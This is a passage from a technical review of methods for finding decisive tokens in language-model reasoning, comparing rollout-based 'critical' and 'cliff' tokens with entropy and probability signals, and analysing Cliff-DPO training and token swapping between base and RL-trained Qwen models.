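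Those figures make solutions look more erratic than they are. With 128 rollouts, the difference between two estimates near 50% has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so a solution whose true chance of success stayed at 50% throughout would fail the test about two-thirds of the time. Another of their measures is more reliable because it counts only drops of at least 30 points, which noise rarely produces. On AIME 2024, between 5% and 41% of correct solutions, depending on the model, had such a drop and then recovered. Pivotal Token Search probably misses some of these drops. Someone collecting training pairs can take more from other questions, but the missed drops are a serious problem for someone trying to find out why a particular solution failed.

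### Critical tokens

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) looked for the point in a wrong solution after which the model almost never reaches the right answer. They ran 64 rollouts from every token of 200 incorrect solutions, half to school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and half to competition problems (MATH). They define the *critical token* as the first one after which all 64 rollouts fail, provided that success stays below 5% after every later token. In one example, the critical token is "owed", where "paid" would usually have led to the right answer.

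Lin and colleagues found a critical token in 199 of the 200 incorrect solutions, but nearly every incorrect solution must have one. The success probability is zero by the end, so there is almost always a point where it reaches zero and stays there, even if it fell gradually. Their replacement test is better evidence. When they made the model choose a different token at the same position, about 30% of single attempts succeeded.

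In 65% of the arithmetic solutions and 87% of the competition ones, the critical token was not the token that people marked as the first mistake. In the competition problems, it came before the marked error 56 times, meaning that the text had already made a mistake almost inevitable. It came after the error 31 times, meaning that the model could still have corrected itself.

The definition also has a blind spot. If one token cuts the chance of success from 80% to 30% and a later token cuts it from 30% to zero, only the later one is critical. (The term has a second meaning as well. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies it to a token in a correct solution for which every likely substitute leads to a wrong answer.)

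### Cliff tokens

In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues count any sharp drop, whether or not it reaches zero. They tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families, on 230 problems: 100 from GSM1K (school arithmetic), 100 from MATH500 and all 30 from AIME 2025. Each model wrote one response to each problem, 1,610 in total. They then ran 64 rollouts from every position in each response, stopping early only when every rollout had failed at 20 consecutive tokens. This took 4,047 GPU-hours, or about 2.5 per response.

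A token is a *cliff token* if

p̂ₜ₋₁ − p̂ₜ > 0.1 + 1.645 × SE

where p̂ₜ₋₁ and p̂ₜ are the estimated success probabilities before and after it, and SE is the standard error of their difference:

SE = √[ p̂ₜ₋₁(1 − p̂ₜ₋₁)/64 + p̂ₜ(1 − p̂ₜ)/64 ]

The 1.645 comes from a one-sided test at the 95% level. If the true drop were exactly 10 points, noise would put the estimate over the threshold about 5% of the time.

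Qwen3-4B's response to the first AIME problem contains a token at which the estimate falls from 0.69 to 0.34. The standard error is √[(0.69 × 0.31 + 0.34 × 0.66)/64], or about 0.083, so the drop of 0.35 is well above the threshold of 0.1 + 1.645 × 0.083, or about 0.236. A second cliff follows, from 0.44 to 0.16. The model then writes "But wait", corrects its arithmetic and reaches the right answer. The visible mistake is a miscalculated value of 443, and neither cliff token is part of it.

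The threshold ranges from 0.18 to 0.24, so a response whose success probability never reaches 0.18 cannot contain a cliff. This limit excludes more than half of the incorrect responses by the weakest model, Llama-3.2-1B. The rule found 709 cliff tokens in 358 responses (22%) and none in the rest.

To test whether these tokens cause failures, Ko and colleagues took the first cliff in each incorrect response and ran new rollouts from just before it and just after it. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, pass@1 (the share of single attempts that succeed) was 60% from before the token and 23% from after it. This is good evidence because the new rollouts are independent of the ones that identified the token. In every response, at least one of 64 attempts from before the cliff also succeeded, but this is weaker evidence because the rule already requires an estimated success rate of at least 18% there, and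 at that rate 64 failures in a row would almost never happen.

Restarting before the first cliff gave better results than restarting before Lin and colleagues' critical token in 18 of 19 comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, the average success rate over all incorrect responses was 43% when restarting before the first cliff, counting responses without a cliff as zero, and 12% when restarting before the critical token. This too follows partly from the definitions, since a cliff, unlike a critical token, has to start from a reasonable chance of success.

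Of the 358 responses that contained at least one cliff, 32.4% still ended with a correct answer. The share was 51.5% for Qwen3-8B and 23.2% for Llama-3.2-1B, which Ko and colleagues take as a sign that larger models are better at correcting themselves.

### Cliffs at near-certain tokens

If cliffs were simply unlucky draws, they would rarely be greedy tokens. In fact, between 38% and 82% of each model's cliff tokens were its top choice. Ko and colleagues therefore sort cliffs into three types:

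- A *deterministic* cliff is a greedy token at a position with entropy below 0.056 nats, which implies that it had a probability above 99%. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)
- An *uncertain* cliff is a greedy token at a position with higher entropy.
- A *sampled-off* cliff is a token other than the greedy one, at a position with higher entropy.

The last column of the table below is an average calculated from the published results before and after the first cliff in each response, including responses that ended correctly.

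| Model | Cliffs | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off | Deterministic share of all tokens | Drop in new rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 47.9% | 34.4% | 17.7% | 69.1% | 8 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 72 | 44.4% | 36.1% | 19.4% | 73.9% | 10 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 124 | 29.8% | 41.9% | 28.2% | 64.3% | 15 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 127 | 22.0% | 25.2% | 52.8% | 66.8% | 26 points |
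| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | 16.8% | 25.3% | 54.7% | 73.5% | 24 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 111 | 9.0% | 28.8% | 62.2% | 74.3% | 26 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 84 | 45.2% | 29.8% | 21.4% | 77.6% | 13 points |

Within the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, larger models have fewer sampled-off cliffs and more deterministic ones. Ko and colleagues conclude that as models grow, their errors are less often due to chance and more often nearly certain to occur.

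This conclusion has a serious problem, because a deterministic cliff can't be a real drop. The success probability before a draw is already an average over the possible tokens, so a token with a probability above 99% can lower it by less than 1 point. Yet the rule requires a measured drop of at least 18 points. The 207 deterministic cliffs, 29% of the total, are therefore almost certainly sampling noise. The only other explanation I can't rule out from the published results is a software artefact, such as a restarted prefix being split into different tokens.

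Noise on this scale is expected. When the true success probability stays at 0.5, the rule raises a false alarm at about one position in 300, so a response that stays near 0.5 for a few hundred tokens will probably show a false cliff. Every cliff showed a drop of at least 18 points when the rule found it, but in new rollouts the drop at the first cliff averaged about 23 points in responses that ended incorrectly and only 11 in those that ended correctly. So some of the 32.4% that appeared to recover probably never had a real drop in success probability.

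Ko and colleagues tried to save compute by comparing success probabilities only at the ends of four-token chunks, but this found only 41% of the cliffs. They attribute the misses to drops that reverse within a chunk. A real drop could reverse within three tokens, but a drop caused by a single bad estimate almost always does, so the misses also suggest that some of the cliffs are estimation errors.

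Deterministic cliffs also allow a rough estimate of how many other cliffs are false, if we assume that false alarms are equally common for all types of token. Deterministic tokens make up 69.1% of Qwen3-8B's text, so if they produced 47.9% of its cliffs by chance, about 69% of all its cliffs are false. The same calculation gives 33% for Llama-3.1-8B and 12% for Llama-3.2-1B. When we subtract the estimated false alarms, sampled-off cliffs make up 45% to 51% of the remainder in the three Qwen3 models and 70% to 76% in the three Llama models. The share no longer falls as the models get larger, so the trend with size may be an effect of noise. The difference between families seems to remain, although the two families used different sampling settings, which also affect how often a model departs from its top choice.

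Pivots tend to be less probable than other tokens, but they are not especially rare. By the same averaging argument, a token that really lowers the success probability by 18 points cannot have a probability above 82%. Tokens other than the top choice make up only 3% to 5% of the text but 18% to 62% of the cliffs. In the three models for which Ko and colleagues report averages, sampled-off cliff tokens had a mean probability of 20% to 29%, and uncertain ones 56% to 63%. A search restricted to tokens below 5% or 10% would therefore miss many cliffs. The next section considers how many false leads it would return.

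A model can still be almost certain to make a mistake. Suppose it writes "7 × 8 = 54" and gives "54" a probability of 99.9%. Its chance of success is already low before it writes "54", so the drop comes earlier, at the token that committed it to multiplying 7 by 8. If every solution it might write includes that multiplication, its chance of success is low from the start and there is no drop. Finding such a mistake requires replacing "54" with an unlikely alternative, such as "56", and measuring how often the model then succeeds.

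### Training on each type of cliff

Ko and colleagues next asked which cliffs make the best training data. They found cliffs in responses to the 7,473 GSM8K training problems and tested the ten most probable tokens at each one, with 64 rollouts per token. They paired each candidate that did not count as a cliff, as the accepted token, with the cliff token as the rejected one. They call training on these pairs Cliff-DPO. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test problems that each model solved after this training. For the last two columns, they cut the training set to the size of the deterministic one.

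| Model | Before | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off | Uncertain, equal size | Sampled-off, equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.2 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 83.1 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.3 | 41.5 | 44.5 | 45.6 | 40.7 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 61.5 | 63.7 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 64.5 | 64.0 |

With the full sets, deterministic cliffs were the least useful type for all three models. Much of that gap came from set size, since the other sets were two to twelve times as large. With sets of equal size, the other types' advantage shrank to less than a point for two of the models, and deterministic cliffs were more useful for Llama-3.2-1B.

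There is also a mathematical reason to expect less from near-certain tokens. For a single pair, the quantity that DPO minimizes is

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r)) ] )

Here a is the accepted token and r is the rejected one. π gives their probabilities under the model in training, and π₀ gives them under the original model. The function σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β is a constant, set to 0.1 in Cliff-DPO. Because both tokens follow the same prefix, the formula depends only on the difference between their scores, and the gradient on those scores at the first training step is the same size whatever the probabilities are. The effect on a token's probability, however, depends heavily on its starting value. Lowering the score by 0.2 reduces a probability of 60% to 55%, but reduces one of 99.9% only to 99.88%.

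Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, calculate how far training must go before the model prefers the accepted option. If the original model rated the rejected option eᶜ times as probable as the accepted one, the ranking flips only when L falls to −log σ(βc). L starts at 0.693 and has to reach 0.659 if the rejected token was twice as probable as the accepted one, or 0.406 if it was 999 times as probable, which is a reduction more than eight times as large. In an experiment with whole responses, they found that fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had flipped when overfitting began.

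The probabilities that Ko and colleagues measured on other problems fit this account. Training on deterministic cliffs lowered the probability of such tokens by at most 0.06 points, compared with up to 4.99 points for uncertain cliffs and 2.72 for sampled-off ones. But a simpler possible explanation is that deterministic cliffs are noise and the rejected tokens were never mistakes. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. To do that, researchers would need near-certain tokens that really are wrong, which they could identify by forcing in alternatives.

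It is also unclear why the other types help. Ko and colleagues tested the trained models on GSM8K with greedy decoding, which never selects a sampled-off token. Training on those cliffs still raised Llama-3.2-1B's score by 6.3 points, so it must have changed the model's top choices at other positions.

Lin and colleagues choose tokens with a method that takes less computation. They train one copy of a model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones, then penalize the tokens in a wrong solution to which the second copy assigns a much higher probability than the first. When Ko and colleagues ran this method, called cDPO, on the same three models, the models scored 84.7, 45.1 and 66.4 on GSM8K, about level with the best single-type Cliff-DPO results. Cliff-DPO adjusts far fewer token positions, at most about 47,000 for a single type compared with cDPO's 3 to 7 million, but finding them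 takes 64 rollouts from every token of every training response.

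## How well token probability and entropy locate decision points

Many researchers use entropy instead of resampling because it takes less compute, and some define decision points by it. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" and sets the threshold at 0.672 nats, the 80th percentile of a million sampled tokens. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses "decision points" for all positions whose entropy exceeds a threshold.

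A threshold at the 80th percentile marks about 200 tokens in a typical 1,000-token response. By the variance identity, on average at most 6.25 tokens per response can change the chance of success by 20 percentage points or more. About 97% of the marked tokens are therefore not decision points of that size, whatever the model or task.

### Four signals and what they need

- The *probability of the sampled token* is a single number per token.
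- *Entropy* depends on the probabilities of the whole vocabulary.
- The *gap* is the log-probability of the top token minus that of the second. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) uses a gap below 1.0, meaning that the top token is less than 2.7 times as probable as the second, to choose which tokens to test with continuations.
- The *average log-probability of the top k candidates* is (1/k) Σ log P(wᵢ). It reaches its maximum, −log k, when k tokens share all the probability equally.

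The last of these is easy to confuse with the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote, which *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) records as a confidence score. That average covers a whole response, so it can't locate a decision point within it.

Anyone running an open model can read all four signals while it generates text, with almost no extra computation. If they saved only the text, they can recover the probabilities by running the model over it once. The provider of a commercial model decides what is available. In November 2025, according to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for the 20 most probable tokens at each position. These are enough to compute the gap, but the entropy computed from them is slightly too low because they don't show how the remaining probability is spread.

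The table shows these signals for five tokens. The first two come from the GPT-4o solution that Abdin and colleagues measured, and the other three are the invented examples from the start. Entropy and gap are in nats.

| Sampled token | Main alternative | Entropy | Gap | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "negative", 0.31 | "product", 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.76 | Large gain |
| "(a", 0.12 | "(b", 0.88 | 0.37 | 1.99 | Large loss |
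| "2021", 0.03 | "2024", 0.97 | 0.13 | 3.48 | Large loss |
| "Alright", 0.03 | "Okay", 0.97 | 0.13 | 3.48 | None |
| "Wait", 0.50 | "Let", 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | None |

Flagging tokens with entropy above 0.672 selects "negative" and "Wait" but misses "(a" and "2021". Flagging tokens with a gap below 1.0 gives the same result. Flagging every token that was not the model's top choice selects all three consequential tokens, plus "Alright".

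The average over top candidates adds little. With two candidates, it ranks these five positions in the same order as the gap does. With 20, it depends mostly on tokens the model would almost never write. If 15 of the 20 fall from 0.1% to 0.001%, the average drops by about 3.5 nats, but the text the model writes stays practically the same.

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the information the next token carries about the outcome, averaged over the possible tokens, can't exceed the entropy at that position. The choice of year has an entropy of 0.19 bits and carries about 0.05 bits of information about whether the answer will be right. The choice between "Wait" and "Let" has an entropy of 1 bit and carries no information about this. Low entropy therefore rules out a large average effect, although an individual text can still go wrong at such a position,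 as it does after "2021". High entropy is compatible with a large effect or none.

### One action, several wordings

Most false alarms come from the choice of words. Suppose a user asks an assistant to clean up a temporary folder, and the assistant's next token is "Delete", "Remove", "Erase", "Clear" or "Keep", each with a probability of 0.2. Each token looks improbable, with a surprisal of 2.32 bits. The entropy is also 2.32 bits, and the gap is zero. But the probability that the assistant will delete the files is 0.8, because the first four words all lead to the same action.

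If the task succeeds 90% of the time after a deletion and 10% of the time otherwise, the chance of success before the token is 74%. "Keep" lowers it by 64 percentage points and "Erase" raises it by 16, even though the two tokens have the same surprisal.

Entropy splits exactly into a part for the action and a part for the wording:

H = H(action) + Σ P(action) × H(wording given that action)

Here the total is 0.72 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.32 bits, of which wording accounts for 1.6. If the model had only one word for deleting instead of four, the total would be 0.72 bits, or 0.50 nats, which is below the 0.672 threshold. The decision would then no longer count as a fork, even though its consequences would be the same.

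Adding up the probabilities of synonyms doesn't reliably solve this, because a first token often doesn't determine the meaning. "Clear" could begin "Clear the folder" or "Clear instructions would help".

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) uses the same identity to measure how much of the entropy in reasoning texts comes from connectives and formatting. It splits each position into three choices: whether to write a connective, which one, and what content to write otherwise. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the two connective choices drove the entropy at 41% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy. The figure was 21% for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size and 0% to 3% for the older GPT-2 and Pythia models. On a shared set of solutions, only 52% to 60% of the Qwen models' top fifth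 stayed there when positions were ranked by content entropy alone. None of the models tested was larger than 3 billion parameters.

A connective can affect the reasoning as well as the wording, because "But" may begin a correction where "So" would have continued the error. Papamichalis and Ruane found that the choice of connective carries 1.16 bits of information about the next content token. Some of that information must reflect grammar, since different words tend to follow "But" and "So" even when the argument reaches the same conclusion. The measurement also stops at the next content token, so it doesn't show how often connectives affect the answer.

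*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared token entropy with a functional label that marks the tokens used to plan the solution. Most planning tokens were in the top 30% by entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. At many of the others, the alternatives differed only in phrasing.

A different signal can have the same problem. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) measures how far a token's probability moves when the prompt contains extra information, such as a correct or an incorrect solution. The largest movements were again on replaceable words such as "But", "So" and "Wait". The probability of a full stop moved a lot when the stop ended a sentence and hardly at all when it was a decimal point.

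*ARES* (2025) tries to remove the false alarms with a word list. It counts a token only if its entropy is in the top 5% and a GPT model has classified the word as relevant to reasoning. The list excludes digits, which is a serious loss in mathematics. For example, one of the cliffs in *Cliff Tokens* occurs when Llama-3.1-8B writes a 7 instead of a 3 while factorizing 1,092, after which most continuations give the wrong answer.

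### Checking the candidates with rollouts

A more reliable way to remove synonyms is to try them. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, object that entropy methods flag a position where the candidates are "company" and "company's". Their alternative uses entropy only to draw up a shortlist:

1. The model answers a question greedily, and the software selects the five positions with the highest entropy.
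2. At each position, it substitutes each of the three most probable alternatives to the token the model wrote.
3. The model writes ten continuations after each substitution.
4. The position counts as a fork if, for at least one alternative, more than half of the continuations reach a different final answer.

This takes 150 continuations per response, compared with 12,000 in the earlier example of Forking Paths Analysis on a 200-token text.

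Pang and colleagues tested models that judge whether two numbers in company reports refer to the same fact. For a model trained on human explanations before reinforcement learning, frequent forks included "different", "not", "annual" and "operating income". For a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, they included "but", "if", "because" and "possible". The connectives passed a test that choices between synonyms should fail, so a filter that discards all connectives would probably lose some real forks. Words such as "different" and "not" are less informative because they often state the answer in a yes-or-no task.

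The "Company" example is the only evidence the paper offers for an advantage over plain entropy. Pang and colleagues do not report how many shortlisted positions failed the test. The test also compares the new continuations with the original answer, when it should compare them with new continuations that keep the original token. If the model is equally likely to reach either of two answers whichever token it picks at a position, each of the three alternative tokens has a 38% chance that at least six of its ten continuations will contradict the original answer. The chance that this happens for at least one of the three is 76%, and the position then counts as a fork only because the model is undecided. Sampling ten more continuations with the original token in place would expose most of these cases.

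*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) tests entropy on its own. In 500 solutions, the researchers replaced tokens with the model's second choice, let the model finish greedily, and labelled a token a pivot if replacing it made a correct answer wrong. At every cutoff, entropy identified fewer of these pivots than two scores based on a token's influence on the outcome. The label is somewhat unfair to entropy because it counts a token as a pivot even if the second choice had a probability of one in a million. Entropy will correctly be low there, since the model would almost never make that substitution.

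Other results are more favourable. *TIDE* (2026) scores tokens by combining entropy with a second signal. Disturbing the 5% of tokens with the highest scores lowered accuracy by 17.6 points, compared with 3.2 for a random 5%. The high-scoring tokens must include more that matter than a random sample does, but most of them could still be unimportant, because a single bad token can ruin a solution. *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding* (2026) studied an agent that works with several kinds of media and found that 79.2% of its fork steps had entropy above the average for their text. If about half of all steps are above average, such a step is only 1.6 times as likely as a random one to be a fork.

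### How many flags are false

The data in *Cliff Tokens* allow a more exact calculation. A detector's *recall* is the share of cliffs that it flags, and its *precision* is the share of its flags that are cliffs. The two are linked:

precision = recall × (cliffs per token) / (share of tokens flagged)

The simplest detector flags tokens that were not the model's top choice (sampled-off tokens). The last column of the table below assumes one cliff in a 400-token text.

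| Tokens flagged | Model | Share of all tokens | Recall | Flags per 400 tokens | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled-off | Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 17.7% | 12 | 1.4% |
| Sampled-off | Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% | 52.8% | 19 | 2.8% |
| Entropy of at least 0.325 nats | Qwen3-8B | 21.6% | 43.7% | 86 | 0.5% |
| Entropy of at least 0.325 nats | Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 72.4% | 88 | 0.8% |
| Entropy of at least 0.056 nats | Qwen3-8B | 30.9% | 52.1% | 124 | 0.4% |
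| Entropy of at least 0.056 nats | Llama-3.1-8B | 33.1% | 78.0% | 132 | 0.6% |

The assumed cliff rate is higher than the measured rates, which were 0.42 cliffs per response for Qwen3-8B and 0.55 for Llama-3.1-8B. If the responses averaged 400 tokens, the precision of the sampled-off rule would be 0.6% for Qwen3-8B and 1.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, and it would be lower for longer responses. Whatever the response length, a sampled-off token is 5.7 times as likely as an average token to be a cliff for Qwen3-8B, and 11 times as likely for Llama-3.1-8B.

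Precision is low mostly because cliffs are rare. A detector that found every cliff but flagged 12 tokens for each one would have a precision of only 8%. These figures also count only drops, so flagging "negative", which made success much more likely, would count as a false alarm. If large gains are about as common as large drops, precision for decision points of both kinds is roughly double.

Recall is probably better than the table shows, because the previous section estimated that about 69% of Qwen3-8B's cliffs and 33% of Llama-3.1-8B's are false alarms caused by noise. Subtracting these in proportion to each token type's share of the text raises the sampled-off rule's recall to about 51% for Qwen3-8B and 76% for Llama-3.1-8B, and the 0.325 threshold's recall to about 94% and 97%. These figures are rough, since Qwen3-8B had only 17 sampled-off cliffs and false alarms may not be equally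 common for every type of token. But they agree with the mathematics, because an entropy below 0.325 nats means the top token has a probability above 90%, and such a token can't lower the chance of success by more than 10 points.

Most of the sampled-off cliffs appear to be real. Replacing the token at each of Qwen3-8B's 17 sampled-off cliffs with the greedy token raised the chance of success in 15 cases.

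### Entropy as a guide to what a model can forget

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, published in July 2026, describes conflicting results from studies that use entropy to shorten finished reasoning texts. Zeju Li and co-workers reported that removing up to 80% of the lowest-entropy steps left accuracy unchanged, while Huang, Lu and Zhang reported that removing high-entropy tokens could improve accuracy. Of the studies the paper reviews, only the one by Zeju Li and co-workers compared entropy-based removal with random removal.

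The July study made that comparison for six models with 4 to 120 billion parameters, on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. Each model wrote eight reasoning texts per question. The researchers kept between 1% and 90% of each text, choosing sentences by low entropy, by high entropy or at random, and had the model answer immediately from what remained. They divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy with the full text and averaged this ratio over all the fractions kept, so a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy.

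| | Random sentences | Low-entropy sentences, difference | High-entropy sentences, difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 0.777 to 0.932 | −0.129 to +0.011 | −0.082 to −0.056 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 0.876 to 0.973 | −0.045 to +0.016 | −0.052 to −0.001 |

Random selection beat high-entropy selection in all twelve combinations of model and task shown here. It also beat low-entropy selection in ten of them and lost by small margins in the other two.

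The result was different for individual tokens. On mathematics, keeping low-entropy tokens worked better than keeping random ones, and the researchers traced this to digits. Digits usually have low entropy because there are only ten of them, and they carry much of the content in mathematics. The researchers tested this explanation by copying the model's original internal activations into the tokens they kept. Averaged over the six models on AIME 2025, keeping only digits then recovered 90% of the original accuracy with 9% of the text. Reaching the same accuracy took 22% of the text with low-entropy tokens, 32% with random tokens and 78% with high-entropy tokens. When the researchers excluded digits from the low-entropy tokens, it took 70%.

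The copied activations already contain information from the deleted text, because the model computed them with that text in view, so the 9% figure doesn't measure how much text a model needs. Another problem, raised by Papamichalis and Ruane, is that reasoning texts often state the answer before the end, and compression studies, including this one, leave those statements in. In their own tests on GSM8K, deleting those statements and the final sentence from an otherwise complete text lowered the distilled model's accuracy from 75.5% to 41.2%. After that deletion, selecting tokens by any token-level score worked no better than selecting a random unbroken block of the same length.

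The July study is good evidence against using entropy to choose which tokens to delete. It is much weaker evidence about decision points, because deleting a token afterwards tests whether the model still needs it to give the answer. In the sentence about the electricity bill, the parenthesis changed the result when the model wrote it, but a reader of the finished solution could do without it. The model needs the digits of a routine sum later, but it was never likely to write different ones.

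### Filtering before resampling

A signal that takes little compute is most useful when a false alarm leads only to a few extra rollouts. When used to choose where to run rollouts, the probability of the sampled token can serve as a filter that misses no change in the chance of success above a chosen size. A token with probability P can't change the chance of success by more than 1 − P, so someone looking for changes of 20 percentage points or more can skip every token with a probability above 0.8. For Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, that leaves at most about 22% of the text to check. The probabilities must be the ones used in sampling, after any temperature adjustment.

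Measuring a change in the chance of success requires an estimate before the token and another after it, so testing 22% of the tokens could take up to 44% of the original rollouts. If the chance of success stays nearly flat between flagged tokens, as Bigelow and colleagues found it usually does between forks, the estimate before one flagged token can also serve as the estimate after the previous one, which halves the number of rollouts. Testing only sampled-off tokens takes 6% to 10% of the original rollouts and suits someone who wants many training examples and can accept missing some.

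The guarantee covers only the tokens a model generated. Finding alternatives it did not generate requires a different filter, based on the probability of the most likely alternative. To include every second choice with a probability of at least 5%, the limit on the gap must be about 2.9. A limit of 1.0 would exclude the choice between "(a" and "(b".

Filtering works best where there are few ways to say the same thing, as in a multiple-choice answer or a command from a fixed list, because fewer rollouts then go to choices between synonyms. It doesn't work for mistakes the model is nearly certain to make, such as the "54" after "7 × 8 =", because every signal is the same as it would be for a confident "56".

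## How much of the difference between two models rests on a few tokens

If a model assigns high probability to a wrong token, such as "54" after "7 × 8 =", its own probabilities won't reveal the mistake. Comparing its predictions with those of a better-trained model that assigns equally high probability to "56" will locate it. Researchers have used such comparisons to study what reinforcement learning changes. This training can raise a model's score on hard mathematics problems from 8% to 44%, and the improvement could come from slightly better predictions at every token or from very different predictions at a few.

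### Measuring where two models disagree

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B, which had only learned to predict text, with two versions of it trained further with RLVR. One, SimpleRL, was trained with GRPO. The other was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that allows larger increases in a token's probability and drops the usual penalty for drifting from the base model.

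They gave both models the same prefixes, taken from the trained model's responses, and measured the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the two sets of next-token probabilities, P and Q:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log(P(w)/M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w) log(Q(w)/M(w))

where M is the average of P and Q. The divergence is 0 when the models agree exactly and log 2, or about 0.69 nats, when they have no possible token in common. If there are two candidate tokens and training raises the probability of one from 0.72 to 0.99, the divergence is 0.09.

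On AIME 2024, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. This is partly because the next token was already nearly certain at most of these positions, so training had little to change. But that is not the whole explanation, because ordinary fine-tuning of the same base model on another model's solutions changed far more positions.

Meng and colleagues sampled with *top-p* truncation at 0.7, which keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches 70% and discards the rest, and they calculated the divergence after this step. In the example above, both models then keep only the leading token, so the divergence drops from 0.09 to zero. If training instead raises that token's probability only from 0.69 to 0.71, the base model keeps two tokens and the trained model keeps one, so truncation raises the divergence from almost zero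 to 0.12. The truncated measure describes how the models write under this setting, but it is a poor guide to how much training changed their probabilities.

The truncation did not create the sparsity, because estimates from the full distributions were also near zero at the vast majority of positions. But it does limit what we can learn from the study about improbable tokens, since it prevents both models from writing "2021" where "2024" has a probability of 97%.

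### Swapping tokens between models

To find out whether the few divergent positions explain the difference in accuracy, Meng and colleagues let one model write and took tokens from the other only where the two disagreed. They call this *cross-sampling*:

1. Both models compute their next-token probabilities for the current prefix.
2. If the divergence is above a threshold, between 0.03 and 0.1 in these experiments, the software draws the next token from the second model.
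3. Otherwise it draws the token from the main model.
4. The token joins the prefix, and the process repeats until the response ends or reaches 8,000 tokens.

To test a limited number of swaps, they stopped swapping after the first k and let the main model finish alone. The table shows how many swaps it took to reach roughly the second model's accuracy, counting only swaps that changed the text.

| Test | Main model | Swapped tokens from | Tokens changed | Share of response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
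|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | SimpleRL | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
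| AIME 2025 | Base | DAPO | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | under 4.5% |

Swapping in DAPO tokens at random positions instead raised accuracy much more slowly. So the choice of positions matters, and a small share of tokens accounts for most of the difference between these models.

Without a limit on swaps, recovering the accuracy this way adds little to the finding that the two models differ at few tokens. If the software takes the trained model's token wherever the models differ, the result is almost the trained model's own text, because elsewhere the models would have written nearly the same thing. Meng and colleagues also prove, for a similar rule, that the divergence between the mixed texts and the second model's texts is at most the threshold times the expected number of unswapped tokens. With a threshold of 0.03 and about 950 unswapped tokens,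 this bound is 28 nats, which is too loose to guarantee anything about accuracy. The method works because the divergence at most unswapped positions is far below the threshold.

The 38 tokens also don't offer a way to improve a model with little compute, because to find them the software had to run both models at every position of a response of about 1,000 tokens. It drew 75 tokens from SimpleRL, and 37 of them matched the base model's draws. Some of the other 38 were probably tokens the base model could easily have written itself, since two draws from the same even split between two tokens differ half the time.

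On AIME 2025, the base model with 13 SimpleRL tokens scored a little over 1 percentage point higher than SimpleRL. Meng and colleagues suggest that the mixture may avoid some of SimpleRL's failures. But the test had only 30 problems with 32 attempts each, so the difference is within sampling error.

### Dozens or hundreds of tokens, most of them ordinary

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, in both directions. The first few swaps made a measurable difference, but no small number accounted for the whole gap between the models. On AIME 2024, each changed token added 0.44 percentage points on average for SimpleRL and 0.13 for DAPO. These effects are much smaller than the cliffs of 18 points or more that Ko and colleagues looked for within single texts.

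The average over hundreds of responses could rise smoothly even if each response had only one decisive swap, because that swap could be the fifth in one response and the two-hundredth in another. Resampling before and after each swap would distinguish this case from one where every swap matters a little, but the published curves do not. They do show that this base model needs dozens or hundreds of substitutions per response to match its DAPO version.

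Most of the substituted tokens were also plausible under the base model. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's top choice was already among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases it was already the base model's first choice, and training only raised its probability. About 5% of DAPO's top choices had a probability below 1% in the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

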